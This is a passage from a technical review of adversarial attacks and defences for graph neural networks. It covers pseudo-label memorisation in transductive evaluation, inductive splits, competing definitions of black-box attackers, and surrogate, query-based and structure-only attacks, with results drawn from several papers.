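Self-training is a standard way to make up for scarce labels. The defender first trains an ordinary model $f_{\theta'}$ on the labelled nodes and uses it to predict a class for every unlabelled node. These predictions are called pseudo-labels. The defender then trains a second model from scratch on all the nodes, as though the pseudo-labels were real. Combined with adversarial training, the second model solves

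$$\min_\theta \max_{G'} \Big\{ \sum_{i=1}^{m} \ell\big(f_\theta(G')_i,\, y_i\big) + \sum_{i=m+1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(G')_i,\, f_{\theta'}(G)_i\big) \Big\}$$

where $\ell$ measures how badly a prediction fits a label. In practice the defender approximates the inner maximum by attacking the current model afresh in each pass of training and then adjusting $\theta$ on the attacked graph.

The leak occurs in the second sum. It runs over the unlabelled nodes, which in the transductive setting include the test nodes, and trains the model to predict for each of them what $f_{\theta'}$ predicted on the clean graph $G$, whatever the attacker has done to $G'$. This is the stored-copy rule $\tilde f_\theta(G') = f_\theta(G)$, written as a training target instead of a lookup. On Cora, with Gosch and colleagues' recipe, the first sum contains 140 real labels and the second contains more than 2,400 pseudo-labels.

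To see how much this contributes, Gosch and colleagues trained a GCN on Cora with normal training, adversarial training, self-training, and both adversarial training and self-training. The attacker used PGD and could change 10% of the links. Most of the gain in robust accuracy came from self-training. Adding adversarial training to it helped only a little, and adversarial training alone could make the model less robust than normal training did. They found the same pattern with other GNNs, with a training budget of 5%, and on Citeseer. They conclude that the gains Xu and colleagues credited to adversarial training in a 2019 paper came mostly from the leaked pseudo-labels.

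The GCN still lost accuracy under attack, so it had not memorised perfectly. Gosch and colleagues then tried a more flexible model, GPRGNN. It first computes class scores for each node from that node's features alone, using a conventional network, and collects them in a matrix $H$. It then mixes the scores across the graph:

$$\text{softmax}\Big(\sum_{k=0}^{K} \gamma_k\, L^k H\Big)$$

Multiplying by the matrix $L$ once passes scores along one link, so $L^k H$ carries information from nodes up to $k$ links away. The softmax turns the final scores into probabilities. GPRGNN learns the weights $\gamma_0, \dots, \gamma_K$, with $K = 10$ in the experiments, whereas the corresponding mixing in a GCN is fixed. If training sets $\gamma_0$ to 1 and the other weights to 0, GPRGNN ignores links.

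A GPRGNN trained on Cora with pseudo-labels, against an attacker with a budget equal to the number of links, reached 82.0% accuracy on the clean graph. Under the most damaging of four test-time attacks with the same budget, its accuracy was 80.6%. The lowest accuracy under attack was 80.9% on Cora-ML, compared with 81.8% without an attack, and 71.0% on Citeseer, compared with 71.8%. A GCN trained in the same way on Cora lost accuracy quickly as the attack budget grew.

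A graph with that many altered links is of little use for classifying nodes, and GPRGNN had learned to rely on it very little. Gosch and colleagues explain that the model behaved much like a classifier without links and memorised which features went with which pseudo-label. The pseudo-labels came from a model that had used the clean links, so adversarial training let GPRGNN keep the benefit of those links without using them at test time, much as a stored copy of the graph would.

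The same architecture does much worse under attack on test papers it has not seen. On an inductive split of Cora, the accuracy of GPRGNN with self-training and adversarial training fell from 79.9% to 66.3% when PR-BCD (the same attack as PRBCD) changed links at a budget of 25%. In the transductive experiment, the same attack and budget reduced it only from 82.0% to 81.6%. The two drops are not strictly comparable, because the transductive model had trained against a stronger attacker and the test sets differ. Still, the gap between 13.6 points and 0.4 is large, and the propositions predict its direction.

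### Adversarial training on an inductive split

Self-training is legitimate once the test nodes are out of the training graph, because the pseudo-labels then belong to unlabelled training nodes, which are not used to measure accuracy. Gosch and colleagues therefore kept self-training, trained with a budget of 20%, and tested each model with attacks computed against that model. Their attack, LR-BCD, extends PR-BCD by limiting how many links may change at each node. They report averages over three random splits.

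On Citeseer, an LR-BCD attack with a budget of 25% reduced the test accuracy of a normally trained GCN from 72.0% to 45.3%. The same attack reduced the accuracy of GPRGNN with adversarial training from 73.7% to 70.1%. SoftMedian, which Gosch and colleagues regard as the best existing defence, had an accuracy of 61.5% under this attack.

The gain has several sources, and the additional results in Gosch and colleagues let us separate them. The table gives robust accuracy under LR-BCD at a 25% budget. The models in the last column were also trained against LR-BCD.

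| Dataset | GCN, normal training | GPRGNN, normal training | GPRGNN, self-training only | GPRGNN, self-training and adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 45.3% | 50.8% | 63.7% | 70.1% |
| Cora | 47.9% | 61.7% | 67.6% | 70.0% |
| Cora-ML | 48.5% | 57.0% | 65.5% | 74.4% |

Even with no leak, self-training accounts for a large part of the improvement, and on Citeseer for the largest part. Adversarial training adds 6.4 points on Citeseer, 8.9 on Cora-ML and 2.4 on Cora, though the Cora gain is about the size of the standard error and so could be chance. Adversarial training helps a GCN less. On Citeseer, it raised the GCN's robust accuracy from 54.5% with self-training alone to only 56.2%. According to the paper, a GCN can't adjust how it mixes information across links, so it gains little from attacks during training.

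Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound, so Gosch and colleagues also computed certificates by classifying many randomly altered copies of the graph and taking a majority vote. If the majority is large enough, no change up to a stated size can overturn it, except with a small probability of error. On Citeseer, the voting version of the GCN classified 1.7% of test papers correctly with a guarantee that they would stay correct after three added links. For the adversarially trained GPRGNN, the share was 69.1%. The guarantee covers only small changes and applies only to the voting version, but it doesn't depend on finding a strong attack.

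Adversarial training does not always preserve clean accuracy. On Squirrel, a dataset whose linked nodes tend to differ in class, the adversarially trained GPRGNN classified 37.8% of the test nodes correctly without an attack, compared with 42.0% for a normal GCN. Under an attack with a 25% budget, the GPRGNN's accuracy was 33.8% and the GCN's was 15.8%. On arXiv, all training nodes have labels, so there are no unlabeled training nodes for self-training to label. There, adversarial training with a 10% budget roughly doubled the number of links an attacker had to change to push the model's accuracy below that of a classifier that ignores links.

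That last comparison matters because ignoring links is still a trivial defence in the inductive setting. An inductive split prevents a model from memorising its predictions for the test nodes, but a model that doesn't use links is robust to false ones on any split. Gosch and colleagues found that on a small social network, GPRGNN trained against attacks without a per-node limit learned to ignore the graph almost completely. On most graphs such a model has lower clean accuracy, so an evaluator can detect it by reporting clean and robust accuracy alongside those of a link-free classifier.

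### Links that the defender can still remember

An inductive split removes the test nodes from the training graph, but the training nodes remain in the test graph, where an attacker can alter the links between them. Suppose a new paper cites an old one, and the attacker adds a false link between that old paper and another old paper. A model with two rounds of message passing will pass the effect on to the new paper. The defender still has the training graph, and can compare it with the old part of the test graph to find and delete the false link.

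*EvA* lets an attack alter a link only if at least one end is a target node, partly because a defender who had memorised the training graph could easily reverse a change between two training nodes. The restriction also avoids wasting effort on links too far from the target nodes to influence them. Chen and colleagues likewise exclude links in the training graph from those an attacker may modify.

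In a citation network, a defender loses nothing by restoring the old part of the graph. A published paper's reference list does not change, so a new link between two old papers is either false or a correction to the data. On a social platform, two people who both had accounts when the company trained its model may become friends afterwards, and a defender who deletes every new link between old accounts will delete many genuine ones. Whether an evaluation should exclude links between training nodes therefore depends on whether the graph only grows or its old part also changes. The usual benchmarks are citation networks, which only grow.

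A defender with a stored copy of the graph can restore the words of an old paper as easily as its citations, so changes to the features of training nodes are also reversible in a graph that only grows. The attacker can make lasting changes only to new nodes and the links that reach them.

### The same models in both settings

Akhondzadeh and colleagues report both transductive and inductive results, so we can see directly how much the setting changes the figures. All the models below are normally trained on Cora-ML and attacked with a budget of 10%, and the sampling is random in both settings. The attack from *EvA* searches for harmful links by trial and selection instead of following gradients. LRBCD is the same attack as LR-BCD.

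| Model | Attack | Accuracy, transductive | Accuracy, inductive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | LRBCD | 65.8% | 64.4% |
| GCN | PRBCD | 65.5% | 58.5% |
| GCN | EvA | 60.5% | 42.0% |
| GPRGNN | LRBCD | 62.7% | 62.6% |
| GPRGNN | PRBCD | 62.2% | 57.9% |
| GPRGNN | EvA | 56.8% | 42.2% |

Accuracy is lower in the inductive setting in every row, but the difference ranges from almost nothing to 18.5 points. Part of the difference could reflect lower accuracy before any attack. But the GCN's gap under EvA grows from 2.6 points at a budget of 1% to 12.7 points at 5%, so clean accuracy can't explain most of the larger gap. The GPRGNN figures are less certain, with a spread between splits under EvA of about ten points in the transductive setting and eight or nine in the inductive one.

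Some of the gap probably comes from the attack rather than from memorisation. These are ordinary models, without a stored graph or pseudo-labels, so they have no obvious way to retain the clean predictions for test nodes. At a budget of 20%, EvA reduced the transductive GCN's accuracy to 57.4%, slightly less damage than PRBCD, which reduced it to 56.1%. In the inductive setting, however, EvA beat PRBCD by almost 12 points. EvA could in principle have found the changes that PRBCD found, so its transductive search stopped short of the best attack. This search gets harder as the number of target nodes grows, because there are many more links to choose from, and in transductive splits such as the one used by Gosch and colleagues, most of the graph is under attack.

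Robust accuracy in one setting therefore does not predict robust accuracy in the other, even for the same model, dataset and attack. The ranking of the attacks can change too. PRBCD ranks first on the transductive GCN at 20%, while EvA ranks first by a wide margin on the inductive split.

### Does evasion already imply the inductive setting?

Chen and colleagues argue that an evaluator who chooses evasion must also choose inductive learning. In transductive learning, they reason, the training graph and the test graph must be the same, but an evasion attacker changes the test graph. They also point out that an academic network grows every day as new papers appear, so a model for such a network has to handle nodes it has not seen.

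Gosch and colleagues agree with the first argument, writing that a transductive model facing a changed test graph is, strictly speaking, in an inductive setting where only the attacker changes the graph. But their propositions concern this setting, and the defender in it can still store the clean graph. Requiring the test graph to differ from the training graph therefore does not prevent memorisation. Using new test nodes does, but the evaluator has to arrange that separately. Chen and colleagues do so by training on a graph that contains only training nodes, so the weakness affects their argument but not their experiments.

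Researchers have not settled on one setting. *EvA* (ICLR 2026) uses the inductive setting for its main results because of the memorisation problem. Ngo and colleagues' benchmark from the same year keeps the transductive setting for its evasion tests. One advantage of the transductive setting is that the same split also works for poisoning tests, where the model trains on the altered graph, so including the test nodes doesn't give the defender a clean copy.

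Researchers also use the transductive setting out of habit. Gosch and colleagues note that Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed were designed for transductive learning, so robustness research naturally started with that setting. Results on the standard splits are also easier to compare with those in earlier papers.

Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025) give the most explicit defence of the transductive setting in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*. Conformal prediction returns a set of classes instead of a single one, and guarantees that the set contains the true class at a chosen rate, such as 90%. A robust version keeps this guarantee when an attacker has altered the input, and smaller sets are more useful. They tested their method on Cora-ML with a GCN, allowing small changes to the nodes' features, and compared its set sizes with those of an earlier method. Citing Gosch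 and colleagues, they acknowledge that a defender could achieve perfect robustness in this setting merely by memorisation, but argue that comparing the two methods is still meaningful. They list as a limitation that robust sets are harder to construct in a realistic inductive setting.

The guarantee relies on a calibration set, a group of labelled nodes that the model did not train on, whose scores determine how large the prediction sets must be. Calibration and test nodes in a graph influence one another through links, so new nodes can shift the calibration scores. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski also co-wrote *EvA*, which avoids the transductive setting for its main results, so they evidently think the choice of setting depends on the purpose.

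Their justification is sound for the comparison they make. Both methods apply a mathematical bound to the same trained GCN, and neither uses a stored copy of the graph, so the one with smaller sets has the tighter bound. The same reasoning does not extend to defences that learn from the graph during training. In the transductive experiment of Gosch and colleagues, GPRGNN looked far more robust than the GCN, but much of its lead came from being better at memorising pseudo-labels. The transductive setting favoured GPRGNN, so even the ranking of the two models is unreliable.

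## What does a black-box attacker know, and how do attacks use it?

An evaluator must decide what the attacker knows, as well as when the attack happens and what the training graph contains. A white-box attacker can compute the effect of any change before making it, but a black-box attacker has to estimate that effect. How hard this is depends on what "black-box" means, and researchers agree only that the attacker does not know the model's parameters.

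### Competing definitions

In Zheng and colleagues' Graph Robustness Benchmark, the attacker does not know the victim's architecture, parameters or defence. But the attacker has the whole graph, including the test nodes and their links, which is more of the graph than the defender had during training. The attacker also has every label except those of the test nodes, and may query the victim for predictions a limited number of times, though the rules do not set the number. Attackers may also guess the victim's type of GNN and train their own GNN to practise on.

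Ngo and colleagues call nearly the same attacker "gray-box". They define a black-box attacker as one with neither the parameters nor the labels, which excludes anyone who can train a practice model on the real labels. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020) also classes attacks that need training labels as gray-box. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022) uses a looser definition, in which a black-box attacker has the graph but not the parameters, and may also have labels or queries. *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* (2020) treats training a practice model and transferring the result as the standard way to carry out a practical black-box attack.

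As a result, papers can label the same attack differently. Zheng and colleagues' overview classifies Nettack (Zügner et al., 2018) as black-box, while the 2020 survey classifies it as gray-box.

The term "strict black-box" also means different things in different papers. *Blindfolded Attackers Still Threatening* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2022) uses it for an attacker who has no labels, cannot query the victim model and does not know whether that model is a GNN. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (Lan and Yuan, 2026) uses it for an attacker who relies on queries. In *Blackknife* (Gao, Ren and colleagues, 2026), the attacker makes no queries and sees only a small part of the graph, but knows the true classes of the nodes under attack. In *Navigating the Black Box* (2025), which concerns attacks that inject text, the strict attacker knows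 the true classes of some test nodes and attacks others.

| What the attacker has | Zheng and colleagues, "black-box" | Ngo and colleagues, "gray-box" | Lan and Yuan, "strict black-box" | Xu and colleagues, "strict black-box" | Gao and colleagues, "strict black-box" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | No | No | No | No | No |
| Parameters | No | No | No | No | No |
| Defence | No | No | Not specified | No | Not specified |
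| Graph | All of it | All of it | The area around the target, and features of accessible nodes | All of it | Each target's own links, and features of its neighbours and of candidates for new links |
| Labels | All except the test nodes' | Training nodes' | Not needed to measure progress | None | The targets' true classes |
| Queries | A limited number | None | A limited number | None | None |
| Output of a query | Prediction | – | Score for each class | – | – |

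Definitions of a black-box attacker differ mainly in the access they allow to the graph, the labels and queries. Xu and colleagues proposed a scale of five levels, from white-box to strict black-box, based on access to parameters, labels, queries and architecture. On that scale, a gray-box attacker has labels but no queries, and a black-box attacker has queries but no labels. The attacker in the Graph Robustness Benchmark by Zheng and colleagues is allowed both and fits none of the five levels. Comparing two "black-box" results therefore requires checking what each attacker had access to.

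### Surrogate models and transfer attacks

An attacker with the graph and some labels can train a model of their own, called a surrogate, and attack that. Write $g_\phi$ for the surrogate. The attacker trains it on the known labels and then looks for the permitted change that does the surrogate most harm:

$$G' = \arg\max_{\tilde G \,:\, d(G, \tilde G) \le \Delta} \; \sum_{v \in T} \ell\big(g_\phi(\tilde G)_v,\, y_v\big)$$

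As before, $\ell$ measures how badly a prediction fits a label. If the attacker doesn't know the classes of the target nodes, they can use the surrogate's predictions on the clean graph in place of $y_v$. The attacker then gives $G'$ to the victim $f_\theta$. The attack succeeds only if $f_\theta$ misclassifies the targets, whatever $g_\phi$ predicts.

The surrogate's main use is to supply gradients. A link is either present or absent, but the attacker can treat it as having a weight $w$ between 0 and 1 and ask how the surrogate's output would change as $w$ rises from 0. In the running example, the target and its two neighbours have features that add up to 1.2. If the surrogate also averages features, a link of weight $w$ to a node with feature $x$ gives

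$$\frac{1.2 + w x}{3 + w}, \quad \text{whose rate of change at } w = 0 \text{ is } \frac{x - 0.4}{3}.$$

For $x = -2.0$ the rate is −0.8, and for $x = 0$ it is about −0.13, so the attacker picks the link to the node with feature −2.0. Adding that full link moves the average by −0.6, so the estimate is not exact, but it puts the two links in the right order. One gradient computation ranks every possible link at once, so the attacker doesn't have to try them one by one.

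The choice carries over to the victim because most of what determines it lies outside the parameters. Ma, Ding and Mei (2020), in *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, make this precise for a GCN that averages over neighbours in $L$ rounds. Let $M$ be the matrix of averaging weights, so that $M_{ji} = 1/d_j$ if $i$ is a neighbour of $j$ or $j$ itself, and 0 otherwise, where $d_j$ is the number of nodes in $j$'s average. Let $X_i$ be the features of node $i$ and $H_j$ the class scores of node $j$. Then, on average,

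$$\frac{\partial H_j}{\partial X_i} = \rho \, W \, [M^L]_{ji}$$

$W$ is the product of the trained matrices, and $\rho$ is the probability that a path through the network is active, meaning that $\sigma$ does not set it to zero. The result assumes, as a simplification, that this probability is the same for every path. The entry $[M^L]_{ji}$ is the probability that a random walk of $L$ steps from node $j$ ends at node $i$, where each step either follows a link or stays put.

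The factors $\rho$ and $W$ are the same for every pair of nodes, so the attacker needs only $M$ to find the nodes that most influence a target. $M$ can be computed directly from the graph. A surrogate that averages as the victim does has exactly the same $M$, even if its trained matrices are quite different. The surrogate still has to approximate $W$, which determines which features push a prediction towards another class. If both models learned the same task from the same labels, they are likely to rely on similar features.

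The argument fails when the victim combines neighbours' features in another way. Suppose the attacker in the example adds the link to the node with feature −2.0, but the victim takes the median of the four features instead of the mean. The median of 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and −2.0 is 0.3, so the victim still predicts A. The attacker would need three such links to flip the victim's prediction, whereas one was enough to flip the surrogate's. A victim that discards neighbours whose features differ from the node's own by more than 1 would ignore all such links.

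Xu and colleagues describe the problem in terms of graph filters. Averaging over neighbours smooths out differences between linked nodes, which makes a GCN a "low-pass" filter, like audio equipment that removes high notes. Other GNNs keep some of these differences, so an attack designed for a low-pass filter can use its budget on patterns that matter little to them. *Task and Model Agnostic Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks* similarly warns that an attack tailored to a GCN may not work on locality-aware GNNs, which give nodes similar vectors when they are close together in the graph, whether or not their neighbourhoods look alike.

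Ngo and colleagues measured transfer by using the same surrogate for each attack against every victim model. PR-BCD was the strongest of their one-change evasion attacks on Cora, with a misclassification rate of 32.1% against a GCN. The same attack reached only 8.1% against GNNGuard, which gives less weight to links between dissimilar nodes. On Citeseer, the rates were 34.5% against the GCN and 3.1% against GNNGuard. The crude baseline that picks links from features and degrees reached 4.7% against GNNGuard on Citeseer, so the surrogate's gradients gave no advantage there, although this difference is smaller than the spread between runs.

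A low figure of this kind could mean that the victim withstands link changes or that the surrogate led the attack to change the wrong links. Ngo and colleagues found only marginal differences between PR-BCD with a fixed surrogate and a version computed on the defended model itself, which favours the first explanation in their experiments.

The gap between victims can also be large without any defence. Gao and colleagues ran HGAttack, an earlier surrogate-based attack, on five GNNs for graphs with several kinds of nodes. On ACM, where the models classify papers by research area, HGAttack was allowed six link changes per target. Among targets that the victim had originally classified correctly, its success rate ranged from 30% against RE-GNN to 95% against SeHGNN. Gao and colleagues' own attack did better against three of the other models than against SeHGNN, so SeHGNN is not simply the most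 fragile of the five. A transfer attack's success rate therefore depends on both the surrogate and the victim, and an evaluator who tested only one victim could have reported 30% or 95%.

The choice of surrogate can also give the attacker information that the black-box setting is supposed to withhold. *Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective* (2025) compares a new query attack with several gradient attacks, and gives the gradient attacks surrogates with the victim's own architecture. This favours the gradient attacks, so a win over them is more convincing, but they would probably transfer less well to a victim whose architecture the attacker had to guess.

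### Attacks guided by queries

A query attack uses the victim model's own predictions instead of relying on a surrogate. The attacker makes a change, observes the new prediction, and uses it to choose the next change. The method depends heavily on what the victim returns.

In the running example, suppose the attacker links fake nodes to the target one at a time, each with feature −0.5. The target's average falls from 0.4 to 0.175, then to 0.04, then to −0.05. If the victim returns scores, the attacker learns after the first fake node that the approach is working. If the victim returns only the class, the answer stays A until the third fake node changes it to B, so the attacker cannot tell after adding each of the first two whether it helped.

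Recent attacks of this type mostly add a fake node because that does not require control of existing accounts or papers. The hard part is choosing the fake node's features, since a paper in Cora has 1,433 possible words. Zhao and Zhang (2025), in *Highly Imperceptible Black-Box Graph Injection Attacks with Reinforcement Learning*, choose them one by one using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Each action adds one feature to the fake node, which is linked to the target. The reward is the rise in the victim model's loss on the target, plus a bonus if the prediction flips. An attempt ends when the target is misclassified or the feature budget runs out.

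Each new feature therefore requires a query, so a fake paper with 20 words requires 20. But the program also uses queries to learn which words to choose, through many such attempts. A query limit is not very informative unless it includes the queries used for learning.

Lan and Yuan use the same kind of reward in their attack, TIRBA. They compute the loss against the victim's original prediction, so the attacker doesn't need the target's true class. To narrow the search, the attack first finds the target's second most likely class under the victim model. It then steers the fake node's features towards the average features of accessible nodes in that class.

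Their main experiment allows one fake node and one link per target. The link must go to the target, so the attacker chooses only the fake node's features. The table gives the share of target nodes in Cora that each victim misclassified. SGC is a GCN without the function $\sigma$. APPNP spreads class scores across the graph much as GPRGNN does, but with fixed weights. GAT learns how much weight to give each neighbour. G2A2C is an earlier reinforcement learning attack that also queries the victim.

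| Victim | No attack | Random fake node | PGD | G2A2C | TIRBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 19.8% | 23.7% | 48.0% | 33.1% | 63.8% |
| SGC | 21.5% | 26.1% | 48.3% | 38.6% | 69.1% |
| APPNP | 31.4% | 34.4% | 40.2% | 34.1% | 68.7% |
| GAT | 21.0% | 22.0% | 44.8% | 26.5% | 51.1% |

These rates include nodes that the victim got wrong without any attack. For the GCN, TIRBA added 44 points to the 19.8% that were already wrong, about three times as much as G2A2C added. The gain was smallest against GAT, perhaps because GAT learns how much weight to give each neighbour and can give less to a strange new one. The APPNP model misclassified almost a third of the nodes before the attack, far more than the other models did on the same data, so it was probably not well tuned. Ngo and colleagues found that the way the victim is trained strongly affects how successful attacks appear to be, which is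 a reason for caution about the APPNP row.

A random fake node does little damage, so the queries are clearly useful to the attacker. We don't know how useful each query is, because Lan and Yuan say the number of queries is limited but don't give it. The comparison between TIRBA and G2A2C would mean more if both had used the same number. The 2025 paper on query-based injection allows G2A2C the same maximum number of queries per node as its own attack. *Cluster Attack* (2021) had already aimed to use few queries and access only a few nodes.

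An attacker without labels can also query the victim model for its predictions on some nodes, train a surrogate on those predictions and use it for a transfer attack. The surrogate learns to imitate the victim, including its mistakes.

Xu and colleagues object to letting the attacker query the model at all. They give the example of a bank's credit-risk model, which only the bank's staff can use, so a customer trying to improve a credit score cannot query it. Where queries are possible, Xu and colleagues expect the defender to notice and block them.

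### Attacks that need only the graph

An attacker with no labels and no queries can't train a surrogate or measure whether a change helps. The attacker still has the graph and knows that nearly every model in this literature passes information along the graph's links. Xu and colleagues' attack, STACK, therefore searches for the link changes that most alter how information spreads, regardless of what the model later does with it.

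Let $A$ be the matrix with a 1 for each linked pair of nodes and for each node paired with itself, and let $D$ be the diagonal matrix of the row sums of $A$. Xu and colleagues define a general filter

$$S = D^{-\alpha} A D^{-1+\alpha}, \quad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

With $\alpha = 1$ this is the matrix of averaging weights, the same as $M$ above, and with $\alpha = 1/2$ it is the GCN's rule. The attacker chooses the changed matrix $A'$, with its filter $S'$, that maximises

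$$\big\lVert (S')^k - S^k \big\rVert_F$$

This is the square root of the sum of squared differences between corresponding entries of the two matrices. Information spreads over $k$ steps, and Xu and colleagues recommend $k$ = 1 or 2 for a GCN.

A small example has the target, its two neighbours and an isolated fourth node, with $\alpha = 1$ and $k = 1$. If the fourth node is linked to the target, the squared changes in the entries of $S$ sum to 0.58. If it is linked to one of the neighbours instead, they sum to 0.67, because the neighbour has fewer links, so a new one takes a larger share of its average. The attacker therefore chooses the second link, and needs no features or labels to do so.

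The attacker does not know the victim's $\alpha$, and different values would lead to different choices. Xu and colleagues avoid this by working with the eigenvalues of $S$, a set of numbers that summarise how the filter stretches or shrinks different patterns on the graph. For any $\alpha$,

$$D^{\alpha - 1/2}\, S\, D^{1/2 - \alpha} = D^{-1/2} A D^{-1/2}$$

so every version of $S$ has the same eigenvalues as the GCN's. The attack maximises a lower bound on the original objective that depends only on these numbers. Recomputing them exactly for every candidate change would take too long, so the attack estimates them.

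With no access to the model, STACK reduced macro-F1 by 5.5% in node classification and by 29.5% in graph classification, where the model assigns a class to a whole graph. Macro-F1 accounts for false positives and false negatives in each class, then averages over the classes so that small classes count as much as large ones. Hiding the model and refusing queries therefore does not stop an attacker completely. But the effect on node classification is small, probably because STACK targets the filter rather than the predictions. A new link between two papers on the same subject can change the filter a lot while leaving both predictions unchanged or even more secure.

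Other attacks use the same idea. GF-Attack, from *A Restricted Black-box Adversarial Framework Towards Attacking Graph Embedding Models* (2019), tries to damage the filter's output by changing how well a few of its main components approximate it. Chang, Rong and colleagues extended it in *Adversarial Attack Framework on Graph Embedding Models with Limited Knowledge* (2021) and stressed that it needs neither labels nor predictions. Xu and colleagues class GF-Attack as "restricted black-box", two levels below their own setting, because it requires limited knowledge of the victim model. The attack in *Graph Structural Attack by Perturbing Spectral Distance* (2021) chooses the links that most shift the graph's eigenvalues and was tested under both evasion and poisoning.

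TANDIS, the attack in *Task and Model Agnostic Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks*, uses a simpler measure. It tries to change which nodes lie within $k$ links of the target. If $N$ is that set before the attack and $N'$ the set afterwards, the distortion is

$$1 - \frac{|N \cap N'|}{|N \cup N'|}$$

Suppose $N$ contains only the target and its two neighbours, and $k = 2$. Linking the target to an isolated node gives a distortion of 1 − 3/4 = 0.25, while linking it to a node with ten other neighbours adds eleven nodes and gives 1 − 3/14 ≈ 0.79. Finding the best set of changes is NP-hard even for $k = 2$, so the attack trains a model to predict which links will cause the most distortion. The paper reports that TANDIS is up to 50% more effective on average than earlier black-box evasion attacks, and more than 1,000 times faster.

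### What a single query adds

*PEANUT* (Kohli and Sikdar, 2026) also attacks the way information spreads. It needs no gradients, training or surrogate, but the attacker must query the victim once for the scores of all nodes. The attacker then adds fake nodes whose features are all zero.

Such a node contributes nothing of its own, but it passes information between the real nodes linked to it. In a two-round SGC, the matrix of class scores is $Z = S^2 X \Theta$, where $X$ holds the features and $\Theta$ the trained parameters. Write $S_v$ for the matrix of links between real and fake nodes, which Kohli and Sikdar treat as an addition that leaves the rest of $S$ unchanged. Two rounds then include the route from a real node to a fake one and back, so the scores of the real nodes change by

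$$Z_p - Z = S_v S_v^\top X \Theta$$

Kohli and Sikdar prove that the $S_v$ that makes this change largest for a given budget links each fake node to the real nodes in proportion to the entries of the dominant eigenvector of $X\Theta(X\Theta)^\top$. The attacker doesn't know $\Theta$, so the black-box version uses the scores $Z$ from the query in place of $X\Theta$, which makes the attack somewhat weaker.

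On Cora, an SGC classified 86.9% of the test papers correctly without an attack. The figures below are the percentage points of accuracy each attack removed. The random attack gives the links random weights and makes no queries.

| Fake nodes, as a share of the graph | PEANUT's attack | Random link weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (27 nodes) | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 5% (135 nodes) | 41.6 | 33.3 |
| 10% (270 nodes) | 58.7 | 56.4 |

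The query added about eight points of damage at 5% and almost none at the other two sizes. At 5%, even the random attack did more damage than four published attacks that Kohli and Sikdar ran for comparison, which removed 9.8 to 28.3 points. Most of the damage must therefore come from something the two attacks in the table share, most likely the form of the links.

Links in this attack can have fractional weights, and the budget limits the sum of the squared weights. A budget that allows 100 ordinary links also allows 10,000 links of weight 0.1, whose total weight is ten times as large, so each fake node can link weakly to a large part of the graph. Kohli and Sikdar state that the attack works on models that accept fractional weights unchecked, and that filtering the input would remove much of the harm. The large figures mainly measure this weakness in the software, not the power of a one-query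 attacker in a network where a citation either exists or does not.

### Attackers with a partial view

Most attackers in the previous two sections could reach any part of the graph they needed, although TANDIS allows link changes only among the target and a given set of accessible nodes. Ma and colleagues objected that attackers can't hack whichever accounts would be most useful, least of all celebrity accounts. In their setting, the attacker can alter only 1% of the nodes, and none with more than a certain number of links. The attacker has no parameters, training labels or predictions, but still uses the links of the whole graph to choose which nodes to alter.

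The choice follows from the formula for $\partial H_j / \partial X_i$ above. Changing node $i$ affects every node $j$ in proportion to $[M^L]_{ji}$, so its total influence is the sum of column $i$:

$$I_i = \sum_j [M^L]_{ji}$$

In the running example with one round, the target averages over all three nodes, and each of its two neighbours averages over two. The target's score is the sum of its shares in these averages, 1/3 + 1/2 + 1/2 ≈ 1.33. Each neighbour has a share only in the target's average and its own, so it scores 1/3 + 1/2 ≈ 0.83. An attacker who could alter one of the three nodes would choose the target.

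Altering the nodes with the highest scores raised the victim's loss as predicted, but it did not increase the number of misclassified nodes by much. Influential nodes tend to influence the same nodes, and pushing an already misclassified node further does not add another error. Ma and colleagues therefore changed how the attack selects nodes. For each node $j$, it lists the 30 nodes with the most influence on $j$. It then repeatedly picks the node that appears on the most lists, removes those lists, and excludes the picked node's direct neighbours from later picks.

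They tested this on Cora with a two-round GCN and with JK-Net, a seven-round model that combines the results of all its rounds. The attacker altered 27 papers, none with more links than the least-linked paper among the 10% with the most links. The table gives the victims' accuracy, averaged over 40 random splits.

| How the attacker chose the papers | GCN | JK-Net |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 85.6% | 86.2% |
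| At random | 81.3% | 68.8% |
| Most links | 78.2% | 60.7% |
| Highest influence score | 79.5% | 71.2% |
| Influence score with correction | 78.5% | 52.7% |

For the GCN, the corrected score did no better than choosing the papers with the most links. For JK-Net it did eight points better, while the uncorrected score did worse than choosing at random. This difference makes sense because altering a paper can affect papers up to two links away in the GCN and up to seven in JK-Net. The attacker did not need to know the number of rounds, since the correction used $L = 4$ for both models, which matches neither.

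However, the experiment did use the victim's parameters. After choosing the papers, the attacker changed the same 2% of features in the same way for each one, using the victim's gradients, averaged over all nodes, to set the direction of the changes. Ma and colleagues defend this as a stand-in for a real attacker's knowledge of the subject, since the features in these datasets carry no usable meaning. A follow-up, *Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks as An Influence Maximization Problem* (2021), concedes that the set-up "is not completely black-box" and adopts a different one. The table is therefore good evidence about which papers to choose, but it overstates what an attacker who had to guess the features would achieve.

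Blackknife is an attack by Gao and colleagues on GNNs for heterogeneous graphs, which contain several kinds of nodes, such as papers and their authors. For each target, the attacker sees the target's own links and the raw features of its neighbours, but not the neighbours' other links. The attacker also sees the features, but not the existing links, of candidates for new links. These candidates are the 5% of nodes of each kind that are most similar to the target's existing neighbours.

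The attack combines these fragments into one graph and trains a surrogate on it, using the true classes of the targets as labels. It then gives each possible link deletion or addition a value between 0 and 1 and follows the surrogate's gradient to raise the score of a wrong class. Finally, it rounds these values to select a few changes. Each change removes one link and adds another of the same kind, so the target keeps the same number of links. Two penalties make the new links harder to detect. The attack does not use the victim model until the changes are final.

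With three such replacements per target on ACM, Blackknife succeeded on 74% to 84% of the targets that the five victims had classified correctly. Against the victim HGT, it succeeded 52.5 percentage points more often than random replacements with the same budget. A surrogate trained on one-hop fragments therefore still gives useful gradients. Its success rate varied much less between victims than HGAttack's did, and Blackknife had the highest average in 41 of the 45 combinations of dataset, victim and budget.

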